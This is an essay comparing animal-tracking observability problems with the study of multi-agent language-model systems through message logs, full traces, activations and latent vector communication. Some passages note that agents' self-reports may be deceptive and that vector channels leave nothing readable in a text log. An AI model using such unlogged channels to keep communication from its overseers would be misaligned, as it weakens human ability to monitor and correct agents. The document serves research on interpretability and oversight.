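# Do complete message logs and access to activations solve the observability problems of animal tracking?

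## What is recorded about animal groups and about groups of AI agents

Collective behaviour is the field of biology that studies how animals move and decide together, such as how a school of fish turns, how a flock lands, or how a troop of baboons settles on a direction in the morning. Many such groups have no animal in charge. A school turns through many small responses of one fish to another, so explaining the turn requires finding out which fish responded to which. The animals can't report this, so researchers film the group, convert the film into a path for each animal, and try to infer from the paths which animals influenced the others. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (2018) describes this inference as a problem biologists often attempt and have not yet solved.

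Groups of AI agents are a newer subject of study. An agent here is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it send messages, run programs and look things up. Developers put several agents to work on one task and let them write to one another. A computer delivers every message and can keep a copy, and whoever runs the models can also read the numbers inside them. Such a group therefore looks far easier to study than a school of fish, but this access may not remove the problems biologists face.

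Those problems are of two kinds, observability and inference. An observability problem exists when something needed to explain behaviour is missing from the record or recorded incorrectly. The inference problem is working out from a record of behaviour what each individual responded to, and why. A sharper camera helps with the observability problem but may not help with the inference problem.

Biologists face three problems when they try to explain animal behavior from film. The first is measurement error, which occurs when the record misses or misstates something a camera could have captured. The second is hidden state, a condition of the animal, such as hunger, that affects its behavior but is not in the record. Both are observability problems. The third is underdetermination, which is part of the inference problem and occurs when several explanations fit the same record equally well, even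 if nothing is missing from it.

### From video to interaction rule

The easiest case is a shallow tank of fish with a camera above it. *TRex, a fast multi-animal tracking system with markerless identification* (Walter and Couzin, 2021) describes the steps the TRex program follows, and other programs follow similar ones. The first step, detection, compares each frame with the empty background and keeps whatever differs, which leaves a set of blobs, most of them one fish each. The software then links the blobs from frame to frame by position and speed. For example, a fish that was swimming left a fortieth of a second ago is probably the blob slightly further left now. A chain of linked blobs is a trajectory, which is a list of positions, each with a time and a label. The last step is identity, in which a neural network (a program that learns from examples) learns what each fish looks like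 and checks that a label such as "fish 7" has stayed on the same animal throughout.

Trajectories are still only paths. What biologists are after is the interaction rule, the way an individual's next action depends on what the others around it do. To estimate one, they go through the trajectories moment by moment, note where a fish's neighbours were and how they were moving, and note what the fish did shortly afterwards. Then they fit a function to all these pairs:

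change in velocity of fish *i* at time *t* + *τ* = *f*(positions and velocities of its neighbours, relative to *i*, at time *t*) + noise

Here *τ* is the reaction delay and *f* is the rule. If, under *f*, fish speed up when a neighbour is far ahead and slow down when it is just in front, the rule contains attraction and repulsion. Researchers still dispute which rules fish use. Because *f* takes only trajectories as input, any error in the trajectories carries over into the rule.

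Occlusion can cause tracking errors. When one fish swims over another, their two blobs in the image merge into one, and the software must reassign the labels when they separate. If it assigns them the wrong way round, the result is an identity swap. Later frames won't reveal the swap if the program uses only position and speed. Walter and Couzin warn that such mistakes accumulate over a long video until the labels are completely shuffled, which is why TRex has the visual check. Poor localisation is a less dramatic error. The label is right, but the program puts the nose in the wrong place or mistakes the tail for the nose, so the animal seems to face the wrong way.

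Lorbach, Poppe and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Recognition of Social Behavior in Rats*, measured how much tracking errors affect the automatic classification of behaviour. A program sorted film of pairs of young rats into eight kinds of behaviour, including following, approaching and pinning the other rat on its back. They then corrected the tracking by hand in two steps. They scored the program with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often its classifications were right with how many of the true cases it found. The average F1 was 0.51 with raw tracking, 0.63 after they corrected identity swaps, and 0.75 after they also corrected the body points. "Following" gained the most from correct identities, rising from 0.27 to 0.56, because a swap makes the rat that is following look like the one moving away.

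The study is small (400 segments from five videos) and old, so its exact figures won't carry over to today's trackers. A classifier trained on clean tracks and tested on raw ones scored 0.42, worse than one trained on raw tracks, and that ranking probably still holds.

### What a swapped label does to a measurement

A small calculation shows how a swap turns into a wrong conclusion about influence. Suppose fish A leads fish B, in the sense that whatever A does, B does one second later. A researcher measures the lead by comparing the track labelled A with the track labelled B. While the labels are right, the result is +1 second. While they are the wrong way round it is −1 second, because the track labelled A now belongs to the follower. If the labels are wrong for a fraction *p* of the time, the average measured lead is

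(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p* seconds.

For *p* = 0.001, the apparent lead is 0.998 seconds, an error too small to notice. For *p* = 0.1, it is 0.8 seconds. For *p* = 0.5, it is zero, so no leader appears in the data even though A led at every moment. Above 0.5, the sign flips and B appears to lead A.

The fraction *p* is the share of time during which identities are swapped. It depends little on the number of swaps, so one long swap can distort the measured lead far more than twenty short ones. In a ten-minute video, one uncorrected swap at the fifth minute gives *p* = 0.5. Twenty swaps that each last a second give *p* = 0.033, and the measured lead is still 0.93 seconds.

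The formula also assumes that wrong labels are unrelated to what the fish are doing, which is doubtful. Swaps happen when animals cross and are therefore close together, which may be when they influence each other most. The average over a whole video can then look good even though the encounters of most interest are the least accurately recorded. In this example, a careful researcher might notice the problem by plotting the individual readings, which are all +1 or −1 and would form two peaks instead of one. Real leads vary much more, so the peaks would blur together.

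### How accurate tracking is now

In the laboratory, the problem of identity swaps is nearly solved. The best figures come from the new version of idtracker.ai, a free program for following unmarked animals on video. Between two crossings, a blob in the video is a single animal. Images from one such stretch therefore show the same individual, and images from different stretches that overlap in time show different individuals. A neural network learns from pairs of these images to place images of the same animal close together and images of different animals far apart in an eight-dimensional space. The program then sorts all the images into one cluster per animal. A wrong guess at one crossing doesn't carry over to the next, because the program labels each animal by its appearance rather than its earlier position.

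The developers tested the program on 33 ten-minute videos of mice, fruit flies and zebrafish, with between 2 and 100 animals in each. Their measure is the identification F1 score, or IDF1:

IDF1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the reported positions within one body length of the right animal's true position, false positives (FP) are the reported positions that match nothing, and false negatives (FN) are the true positions that the program missed. The older versions and TRex were run on the same videos, and every program was scored both with and without the moments when animals cross.

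| Program | Mean IDF1 without crossings | Mean IDF1 with crossings |
|---|---|---|
| TRex | 98.14% | 97.89% |
| idtracker.ai, original (version 4) | 98.39% | 98.24% |
| idtracker.ai, previous (version 5) | 99.63% | 99.49% |
| idtracker.ai, new (version 6) | 99.92% | 99.82% |

For two fish that the program never loses sight of, IDF1 is 1 − *p*, because every swapped frame turns two correct positions into two false ones and two misses. A score of 99.82% means *p* = 0.0018, and a lead of one second comes out as 0.996 seconds. With the original version's 98.24%, it would be 0.965 seconds. These scores are means, and a single video can score much lower. The original version scored 69.66% on one video of 100 flies, even with the crossings left out. The last decimal should also be treated with some caution, because the reference tracks began as output of version 5, which people then corrected by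 hand, and any mistake they overlooked may count in the software's favour.

The developers also blacked out a wedge of the arena, so that animals disappeared into it and came out again. The older versions cannot start without at least one stretch of video that shows all the animals at once. The new version's accuracy held up well until only about a quarter of the arena was visible, and then it fell. The test scored only positions outside the wedge, which is a fair way to judge the software. But although a fish that comes out from behind the mask gets its old label back, the record doesn't show what it did there or to which other fish.

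Tracking accuracy drops quickly outside the flat tank. For *VastMAT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,947 YouTube clips of 337 kinds of animal, under water, on land and in the air, and ran eight general-purpose trackers on them. The best IDF1 was 69.2% on new videos of animals that the trackers had met in training, and 56.3% on kinds of animal they had not. Most of the loss comes from animals that the trackers never found. The tracker that scored 69.2% missed 25% of the animal positions in that test (68,519 of 273,774), and 44% on unfamiliar animals. These scores should therefore not be put into 1 − 2*p*, because not every error is a swap. People do not agree perfectly on this footage either. In an audit, a second set of annotators gave consistent identities in 424 of 427 cases, each covering only a two-second clip.

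Tracking in three dimensions is harder because the software has to match each animal across camera views before it can place it in space. *TrackFish3D* (Phurtivilai, Dou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 81.1% on two-camera laboratory film of five real zebrafish, against 95.8% or more on computer-generated fish. The measure, MOTA, starts from 100% and subtracts misses, false detections and identity switches. It counts a switch once, however long the wrong label lasts, so the 81.1% is not comparable with the IDF1 scores above. The tracks also broke about 30 times per sequence and changed identity four times, which matters more for studying influence than the MOTA score does. Appearance, which idtracker.ai relies on, helped little. Adding visual features to the geometry raised the score on the computer-generated fish, which look nearly alike, from 97.7% to 97.9%.

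*WildLIFT* (2026), a method for turning drone video of rhinos, elephants, zebras and giraffes into three-dimensional tracks, assigned 82 identities to 77 animals, while ordinary two-dimensional trackers over-counted by 17 to 38%. Over-counting happens when the software breaks one animal's track in two and labels the second part as a new animal. Even a correct count would not prove the labels right, because the software can swap two zebras' labels without changing the total.

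In an older study, *Multi-view Tracking, Re-ID, and Social Network Analysis of a Flock*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tracked 15 cowbirds flying in an outdoor aviary only six metres long. They gave their tracker a bird's starting point and used it to estimate where the bird landed. The estimate was within ten centimetres of the true position for 44% of sequences of up to 100 frames (two and a half seconds), but for only 16% of sequences of more than 300 frames. A third of the short sequences ended more than half a metre off, in some cases because two birds had crossed and the track had continued with the wrong one.

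Records from the wild are also scarce. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, researchers dived for about 120 hours and obtained 13 hunting scenes that they could film and track.

### What perfect tracking would leave open

Better cameras and software will presumably keep reducing measurement error, but some problems would remain even without it. When Lorbach and colleagues corrected everything by hand, their program still confused approaching with following, because one turns into the other at no clear moment. This is a mild problem of definition, and hidden states are a more serious problem.

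Nakayama, Johnstone and Manica (2012), in *Temperament and Hunger Interact to Determine the Emergence of Leaders*, watched pairs of sticklebacks move between a safe covered area and a risky area where they could feed. When both fish were about equally hungry, the bolder one led and the shyer one followed. The researchers then fed one fish of the pair. When they fed the shy fish, it became less active and the bold one kept leading. When they fed the bold fish, it set out less often, and its shy partner compensated by setting out more often. Someone who had only the film of that last session would see the shy fish starting more of the trips and might well attribute this to its temperament. The cause was that the bold fish was full, which a camera can't show but the researchers knew because they had fed it.

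Hunger can make records of larger groups misleading too. *A multi-scale review of the dynamics of collective behaviour* reports that several experiments have found hungrier fish at the front of moving shoals, where there is more food, and that fish that have fed there drift towards the rear while they digest. A researcher who assumes that the fish in front are leading may therefore be measuring hunger instead.

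Influence can be underdetermined even when the tracking record has no gaps. *Inferring influence and leadership in moving animal groups* (Strandburg-Peshkin, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2018) defines influence causally: an animal has influence if its actions change what others in the group do, and it leads if it does so repeatedly. A tracker records the order of events, such as A turning before B. Researchers often take that order as a sign that A influenced B, and the paper treats it as a useful proxy, but it doesn't prove influence because B might have turned anyway.

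Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues compare two groups of three animals. In one, A draws both B and C towards a feeding place. In the other, A draws B, and B then draws C. Both groups end up where A wanted to go, and A gets the same credit for the group's decision. Even exact timing may not show who followed whom. If A turns at zero seconds, B at half a second and C at one second, C could be following B with a delay of half a second or A with a delay of one second, and every position in the film fits both accounts. But if B leaves the group, C keeps following A if it was following A directly, and loses its link to A if it was following B. To find out which is right, someone has to take B away or wait for an occasion when B doesn't turn.

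According to the same paper, until biologists understand the neural mechanisms behind a decision, the behaviour they measure remains a proxy for influence. Nobody can record those mechanisms in any detail for most animals moving freely in a group. In a language model, the corresponding quantities are activations, which are numbers held in a computer's memory.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "tracking" might be one token or two, "track" and "ing". The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model receives on each run, including the developer's instructions, messages from people or other agents, documents, and whatever the model itself has written so far.

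A model uses two sets of numbers, weights and activations, to turn the context into probabilities. Training produces the weights. A large model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so information about yesterday's work is available to an agent only if some program puts it back into today's context. The network computes the activations from the weights and the context, so they are different for every context. It works in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token. A model with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers has 655,360 activations per token, not counting the intermediate results within each layer. Establishing what the activations represent is much harder than establishing their values.

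Picking the token usually involves chance. The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at *T* = 1, lowering *T* to 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and near zero the program picks the likelier token almost every time. Drawing a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. Because of sampling, the same agent can write different things in the same context, with nothing in its circumstances to explain the difference.

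A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. Developers can connect agents into a group just by adding the messages that one agent writes to another's context.

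### Message logs, full traces and activations

The message log records the sender, recipient, time and text of each message the agents sent one another. A full trace adds everything each agent was given, including its instructions, its context at each step, its tool results, and settings such as temperature.

An invented example shows how much a message log can omit from the full trace. Agents A and B are repairing a calendar program. At 10:02:05 A writes to B that dates in leap years come out wrong, and at 10:02:40 B reports that it has rewritten the date function. Based on these two messages in the log, A seems to have prompted the repair. The full trace also shows that B's instructions listed the leap-year fault as the first thing to fix, and that a test B ran at 10:01:50 had failed on the 29th of February. B therefore had three possible reasons for the repair, and only A's message appears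 in the message log.

An agent's saved context is a copy of its input, and animal research has little that compares. TRex can reconstruct a fish's field of view from the positions and postures of the other fish, so a researcher can estimate which neighbours it could see. The reconstruction is calculated from the tracks, so any errors in them carry over, and it leaves out smell, touch and whether the fish was paying attention.

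Many models also produce stated reasoning, text in which they work through a task before answering or acting. A message log omits this text because the agent doesn't send it. A full trace should contain it, because it becomes part of the agent's context as the model writes it.

Neither record includes activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can save the activations while the model runs, but there are hundreds of thousands of numbers per token, so few would want to keep them all. To avoid storing them, the same person can run the saved context through the same model later and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. This requires the full trace, because a message log does not contain the context. It also requires the weights, which someone who uses a model only through a company's paid service generally doesn't have.

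## The claim that complete records remove the problem

Chris Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains that researchers who can save or recompute every activation in a neural network have an advantage over neuroscientists, who can record only a small share of the cells in a brain. Olah works in interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades most people thought this was impossible, and he names Olah among the first to attempt it systematically.

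Olah lists six advantages that researchers studying neural networks have over neuroscientists. They can record, without noise, how every neuron (a unit that computes one activation) responds to as many inputs as they like, and they can go back to the same unchanged neurons if they missed something. They also have the weights, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections wouldn't give the strength of each one. They can switch off any neuron, set it to a chosen value or edit single weights. Colleagues elsewhere can study exactly the same network, while a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses it when the probe comes out or the animal dies.

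The other two advantages apply mainly to the image-recognition networks that Olah had been studying. Researchers can adjust an image of random noise step by step until it strongly excites one neuron. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron responds to dogs' heads, and if only an ear appears, it probably responds to ears. Such networks also reuse the same weights across the image, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counts about 1,000 for early vision in one well-known network, compared with about 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain.

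Work on language models contains similar statements. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, lists access to every weight and activation among the main differences from neuroscience. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) promises "full observability and measurement precision equal to floating point machine precision". It predicts that researchers will be able to reverse-engineer networks completely, and expects this to take about as much effort as interpreting biological networks. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which contains every instruction the machine will follow but in a form that people can't easily read. The optimists claim that the records contain everything needed for an explanation, though someone still has to find it.

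*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* makes the same point with a thought experiment. Aliens hand over a collection of unique AIs that nobody can copy, pause or run again. Researchers have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes into each AI. Most people would expect little progress, but brain researchers worked under much the same limits, and in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. The essay argues that people should be able to do far better with artificial networks because they have far better access to them. But it also concedes that research on artificial networks had lagged behind research on brains despite that access, which suggests that access was not the main obstacle.

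Some researchers now recommend groups of language-model agents as subjects for similar reasons. In *Conversable Complexity* (2026), Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues address the field of Artificial Life, which builds lifelike systems from software, robots or chemicals. The field's simplest units follow a small table of rules, so they are easy to understand but can do little individually. Language-model agents can do much more, and they interact in ordinary language, so a researcher can read how a norm took hold in the group and even ask an agent why it acted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, also treats access to intermediate steps as an advantage. Najarro and colleagues add that an agent's answers may be deceptive or incomplete and need checking against other evidence, including activations.

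Readable messages alone don't establish that nothing is missing. The case for that comes from the way a language model computes.

### The argument in symbols

Let *W* be the model's weights, *x* its context and *u* a random number used in sampling. One run of the model then has two steps:

*h* = *f*(*x*; *W*)

*y* = *g*(*h*, *u*)

Here *h* stands for the activations and *y* for the next token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same two steps in more detail. The function *f* is the network, which applies its layers in a fixed order and involves no chance. The function *g* turns the result into probabilities, using settings such as temperature, and then uses *u*, a number between 0 and 1, to choose a token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, any *u* below 0.7 selects the first and any higher *u* selects the second. The values of *u* usually come from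 a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but repeats exactly when it starts from the same state.

Over a whole message, each chosen token joins the context for the next run:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ followed by *y*ₙ

The whole message therefore depends only on the starting context, the weights, the settings and the series of random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. Two copies of a model with the same weights, context and random state compute the same probabilities, so the same random number selects the same token. Both contexts grow by that token, so they still match at the next step, and so on to the end of the message.

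An agent therefore has no hidden state that persists outside its context and any external memory. The function *f* takes only *x* and *W*, and *W* doesn't change, so earlier events can affect the agent only through its context. Serving software keeps some activations between steps to save time, but it could recompute them from the same text. By contrast, a stickleback that has just eaten starts the next session with a full stomach, which the film doesn't show.

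It also follows that agents influence one another only through what they read. Suppose A writes something different while B's context and random numbers stay the same. Then *f* and *g* receive the same inputs for B, and B writes the same message. To affect B, A has to change B's context, whether with a message, an edit to a shared file or an action that alters a tool result. This assumes that B has its own series of random numbers. If the two agents shared one, a longer message from A would use up more of it and leave B with different numbers. Nobody can list the channels between two fish so completely, since a fish may respond to what it sees, what it smells or how the water moves.

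Finally, the equations show why the full trace and the weights are enough to recompute the activations later. This doesn't require the random numbers, because *h* doesn't depend on *u* and the saved text already contains the tokens the program chose. Making the agent write the same message again does require them. Rerunning a whole episode also requires the recorded tool results, because a live website or database may return something different the second time.

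### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The weights must stay fixed, and the researcher must have them. If developers keep training a model while its agents work, past events can leave traces in *W*, and the researcher needs a copy of every version. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats direct editing as an important difference between artificial networks and brains, but notes that a model may be available only through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a company's model.

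The trace must also contain every input. Hydari and Iqbal advise developers to log the context as the program assembled it, the model's output, each tool call and its result, and any retries or changes to the agent's memory. Without these records, if two runs begin with the same request and end differently, nobody can tell where they diverged.

Reproducible arithmetic is a less obvious condition. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server normally processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions inside the network. The same request can therefore produce slightly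 different activations at busy and quiet hours. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the message may then change.

This is a small exception to the argument about influence. If A and B run on the same server, A's requests can change the batch size, which occasionally changes B's words even though B has read nothing from A. No information about what A wrote passes to B this way, but it would count as influence under a strictly causal definition.

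Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a small model then gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for a later version. Output can also vary when batch size is constant. In a test for *BlockLock* (2026), a single request, processed alone and without sampling, produced two different texts in four runs. When the researchers restricted which low-level routines the software could use, all the repeats matched exactly.

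These rounding differences matter less to someone who only wants the activations. The recorded text goes into the model unchanged, so a small numerical difference can't change a word and therefore the rest of the conversation.

### Storing activations or computing them again

The case for recomputing is largely one of cost. Take the model from the earlier example, with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, that makes

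80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. A group of agents that works through 10 million tokens produces about 13 terabytes of activations. The text itself, stored at four bytes per token, takes up 40 megabytes, which is some 330,000 times less.

A laboratory could store 13 terabytes of activations for one important run, but ten such runs would take 131. It could instead keep the text and one copy of the weights, and recompute activations only for the stretches of interest. The weights take up 140 gigabytes (70 billion at two bytes each) however many runs there are. Recomputing is usually quicker than the original run because the model can process existing text in parallel rather than generate it one token at a time. A researcher who needs only one layer can store 16 kilobytes per token, or 164 gigabytes for all 10 million tokens.

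The calculation counts each token once, although an agent's program may send the same growing conversation to the model a hundred times. Counting each token once is valid as long as new text is added at the end, because a token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the program replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary, the activations for everything after it change, and the saved ones no longer match what the model computed.

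### The same advantages in animal research

Identifying each agent in a group exactly takes almost no effort, because the software attaches a sender to every message and there are no crossing paths where two labels could be swapped. With a reliable log, the share of time with swapped labels is therefore zero, so swaps do not shorten a measured lead.

An agent's context shows exactly what it had received before it wrote, which is more useful than a timestamp alone. In the earlier example of three fish that turned half a second apart, the last fish could have been following either of the others. If they were agents, the last one's context might contain a message from the second and nothing from the first, which would rule out direct influence from the first. Film of the fish could not rule that out. If the context contained messages from both, it would still be unclear which one the last agent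 had followed.

Animal researchers have to compromise most on repetition. A fish can take the same test twice, but the second time it is older and may remember the first. Some researchers use robots as social partners, which gives them complete control over one side of an encounter, as the biologist Andres Bendesky explains in The Transmitter's *robots marry natural neuroscience experimental control to probe animal interactions*. They can repeat the same stimulus, though the live animal still changes. Control also tends to require small, unrealistically simple surroundings, according to the Max Planck Society's *Unlocking the secrets of animal groups*. Researchers in Konstanz converted an 18th-century barn into a tracking laboratory partly to avoid this.

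Researchers can restart an entire society of agents. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave fifty agents different personas (written descriptions of who they were) and a memory that each could add to. The agents had no task. They could post publicly, write privately or join group chats, and they decided whom to contact. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 simulated hours in total.

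In all ten runs, the agents first talked to many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least five runs were 2.7 times as common as they would be if each agent had kept its usual number of partners but been paired at random. A single run couldn't have shown this, however good its log, because in one run a pair that was bound to form looks the same as one that formed by luck. But Alisch and colleagues found the excess only with one combination of model and personas.

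The researchers could also take measurements without disturbing the group. At eleven points in the run, the software copied each agent's persona, memory and conversation history, and the copies took personality tests outside the running world, so the originals carried on without being tested. A biologist who wants to measure a fish's hormones has to catch the fish, which may change how it behaves after it is released.

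The remaining advantage is that researchers can intervene on any part of the system. Nakayama and colleagues could change a stickleback's hunger only by feeding it, whereas Alisch and colleagues could exchange agents' memories directly. In twenty pairings, they swapped either the persona or the memory between an ordinary agent and one with a strongly authoritarian persona. Each kind of swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor on the tests, and memory had a slightly larger effect. In a restarted world, an agent given another's memory and conversation behaved like that other agent from its next turn on. All twenty pairings used the same authoritarian agent, so memory might matter less with a different one.

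Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* mentions replacing the activations for one token with those for another, and deleting or swapping whole layers. Neuroscientists can silence or stimulate some cells in a living brain, but they have no comparable methods.

### The problem that remains

If all the conditions hold, both observability problems disappear. The trace contains the exact text that each agent received and wrote, so there is no measurement error. No state is hidden, because everything that can affect the next token is in the context, the weights, the settings or the random number, and the researcher has or can recompute all of it. This is a real advance on even the best animal tracking.

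The argument doesn't remove underdetermination. In the earlier example, agent B had three possible reasons to repair the calendar program. The equations show that B's context, with these weights and random numbers, led to the repair, but not whether B would have made the same repair without A's message. Finding out requires deleting the message, running the model again and comparing the results. Full access makes that experiment easy, but its result isn't in the original record.

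State can also stay hidden when every activation is recorded. The researcher has 655,360 numbers for each token, and none of them is labeled "in a hurry" or "doubts what A said". Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks neuroscientists could learn from working with such complete data. When they can't explain a recording from a brain, they often point to a region they didn't record or to a change in the animal's state. With an artificial network they have all the data, so if they still can't explain what it does, their methods of analysis may be at fault.

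## The reply that messages say less than agents compute

A researcher who runs agents through a company's paid service can keep every message the agents send, but generally can't compute their activations. The optimists' argument already fails for this researcher, because a message is a very short summary of the work that produced it. When a model turns its internal numbers into tokens, it discards information that the tokens can't carry, which *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a "discrete bottleneck."

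### How much a token and a vector can hold

The usual way to make the point is to count bits. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, and picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens,

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits,

and no token can carry more than that. The model from the earlier examples has 8,192 activations per layer for each token. Such a list of numbers is a vector, and at sixteen bits per number it has room for

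8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

about 7,700 times as much as a token. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, make the same comparison for a smaller model. They put a token at about 15 bits and a vector of 2,560 numbers at 40,960, a ratio of about 2,700.

Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only if all 128,000 tokens are equally likely, which they never are in practice. When a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the choice carries 0.88 bits on average. The limit for the vector is even less realistic, because a network can't rely on the last digit of every number. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore counts only the reliable bits per number, without specifying how many there are. If, for illustration, two of the sixteen bits per number were reliable, the vector would hold 16,384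 bits, still about 960 times as many as a token.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives lower ratios, between 236 and 471 for three models of different sizes. Its formula divides the number of activations by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it doesn't count sixteen bits for each activation. The ratio is therefore very uncertain, but on all of these estimates the vector can hold far more information than the token.

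### Why the extra room proves little

An activation vector can hold less information than it has room for. With fixed weights, the activations depend only on the context, so they can't take more different values than there are different contexts. A context of 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits, so the vector computed from it can fill at most 13% of its capacity. The context would have to be about 7,700 tokens long before the vector could be full, even in principle.

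Someone who has the full trace and the weights can recompute the activations, so having the activations adds no new information. They may still be useful, much as a worked solution is useful to a student who already has the problem. But the comparison of 17 bits with 131,072 is mainly a warning to people who have only the message log, because they can't recompute the activations without the context and the weights.

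The information lost in a message log is easiest to see at a single word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on how a model reasons about chess, points out that the final vector may represent several plausible next steps, or real doubt about which is right, and that choosing one token discards this information. If one agent gives the word "safe" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.55, both may write "safe", and an agent reading the word can't tell the two cases apart. The agent that wrote the word loses less, because it can still use its stored activations from earlier tokens.

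### Agents that exchange vectors

Some developers try to avoid the loss by letting agents send each other vectors instead of text, which they call latent communication. Researchers can also use these systems to test how much of the vectors' extra capacity agents use.

LatentMAS, a system built by Zou and colleagues, can arrange four copies of one model in a row as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question but doesn't choose any tokens. The software takes the vector from its last layer, adjusts it slightly to resemble a normal input, and feeds it back in as if it were the next word. After up to 80 such steps, the software copies the planner's key-value cache, the activations that a model stores in every layer so that later tokens can refer to earlier ones. It places this cache in front of the critic's own, and the critic continues from there. Only the solver writes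 text. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than their comparison systems, with at least 70% fewer output tokens. The average accuracy gain over agents that exchange text in the same four-step arrangement is 2.8%.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained a receiver to use the last-layer vectors that a sender had computed while writing a plan. On simulated household tasks of a familiar kind, the receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.1% for a model trained on the written plans instead. When the receiver was given vectors from a different task, its success rate fell to 61.4%, slightly below the 62.1% it reached with no message. On a set of mathematics problems, written plans did better than vectors, at 38.4% compared with 36.9%.

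A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender had worked out about the problem. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in LatentMAS by swapping the caches before they reached the receiver. In one experiment, the sender saw four made-up facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense word, and the receiver saw only a question about them with four possible answers. With the right cache, an eight-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from facts that couldn't answer the question, it scored between 23% and 25%, about as well as guessing. With the cache from a different question, it gave the answer that fitted that question about 64% of the time. The vectors therefore carried facts, and the receiver relied on them even when they came from the wrong question.

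On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could have solved the problems alone, the content of the cache hardly mattered. For the main family of models that Cheng and colleagues tested, replacing the right cache with one from another problem changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On medical exam questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4.

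Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar test and found a larger role for content on hard mathematics problems. Adding the vector message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points. A message from a different problem still gave 8.3 of those points, and the other 6.7 depended on the message matching the problem. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that revise a whole draft at once instead of writing word by word, so one agent can send a vector while both are still revising their answers. It argues that for such agents, the number of message rounds matters less than whether a vector becomes useful when the task depends on it.

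These results fit the distinction between room and use. Vectors work well for giving a receiver information it lacks, but a few lines of text could often do the same. In the experiment with nonsense names, a receiver that had the facts in plain text also answered every question correctly, although Cheng and colleagues included this only to check the test, not to compare text with vectors. The evidence that vectors convey something a written message couldn't is weaker, and consists mostly of benchmark gains of a few points.

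A text log of LatentMAS contains only the solver's answer, because the three agents before it produce vectors instead of text. Someone with the full trace and the weights could still recompute the caches, but less reliably than with text. Each vector becomes the next input, so rounding errors can carry over from one step to the next. A reliable record of such a group should therefore probably include the vectors themselves.

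### Different reasons for the same message

The sound version of the reply is that many different computations end in the same message, so the message can't show which of them took place. This argument doesn't require counting bits. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same problem exists at the receiving end, where similar messages can lead to different internal states in agents with different contexts, and different messages can lead to similar states. The paper's argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it follows from the way activations depend on the whole context.

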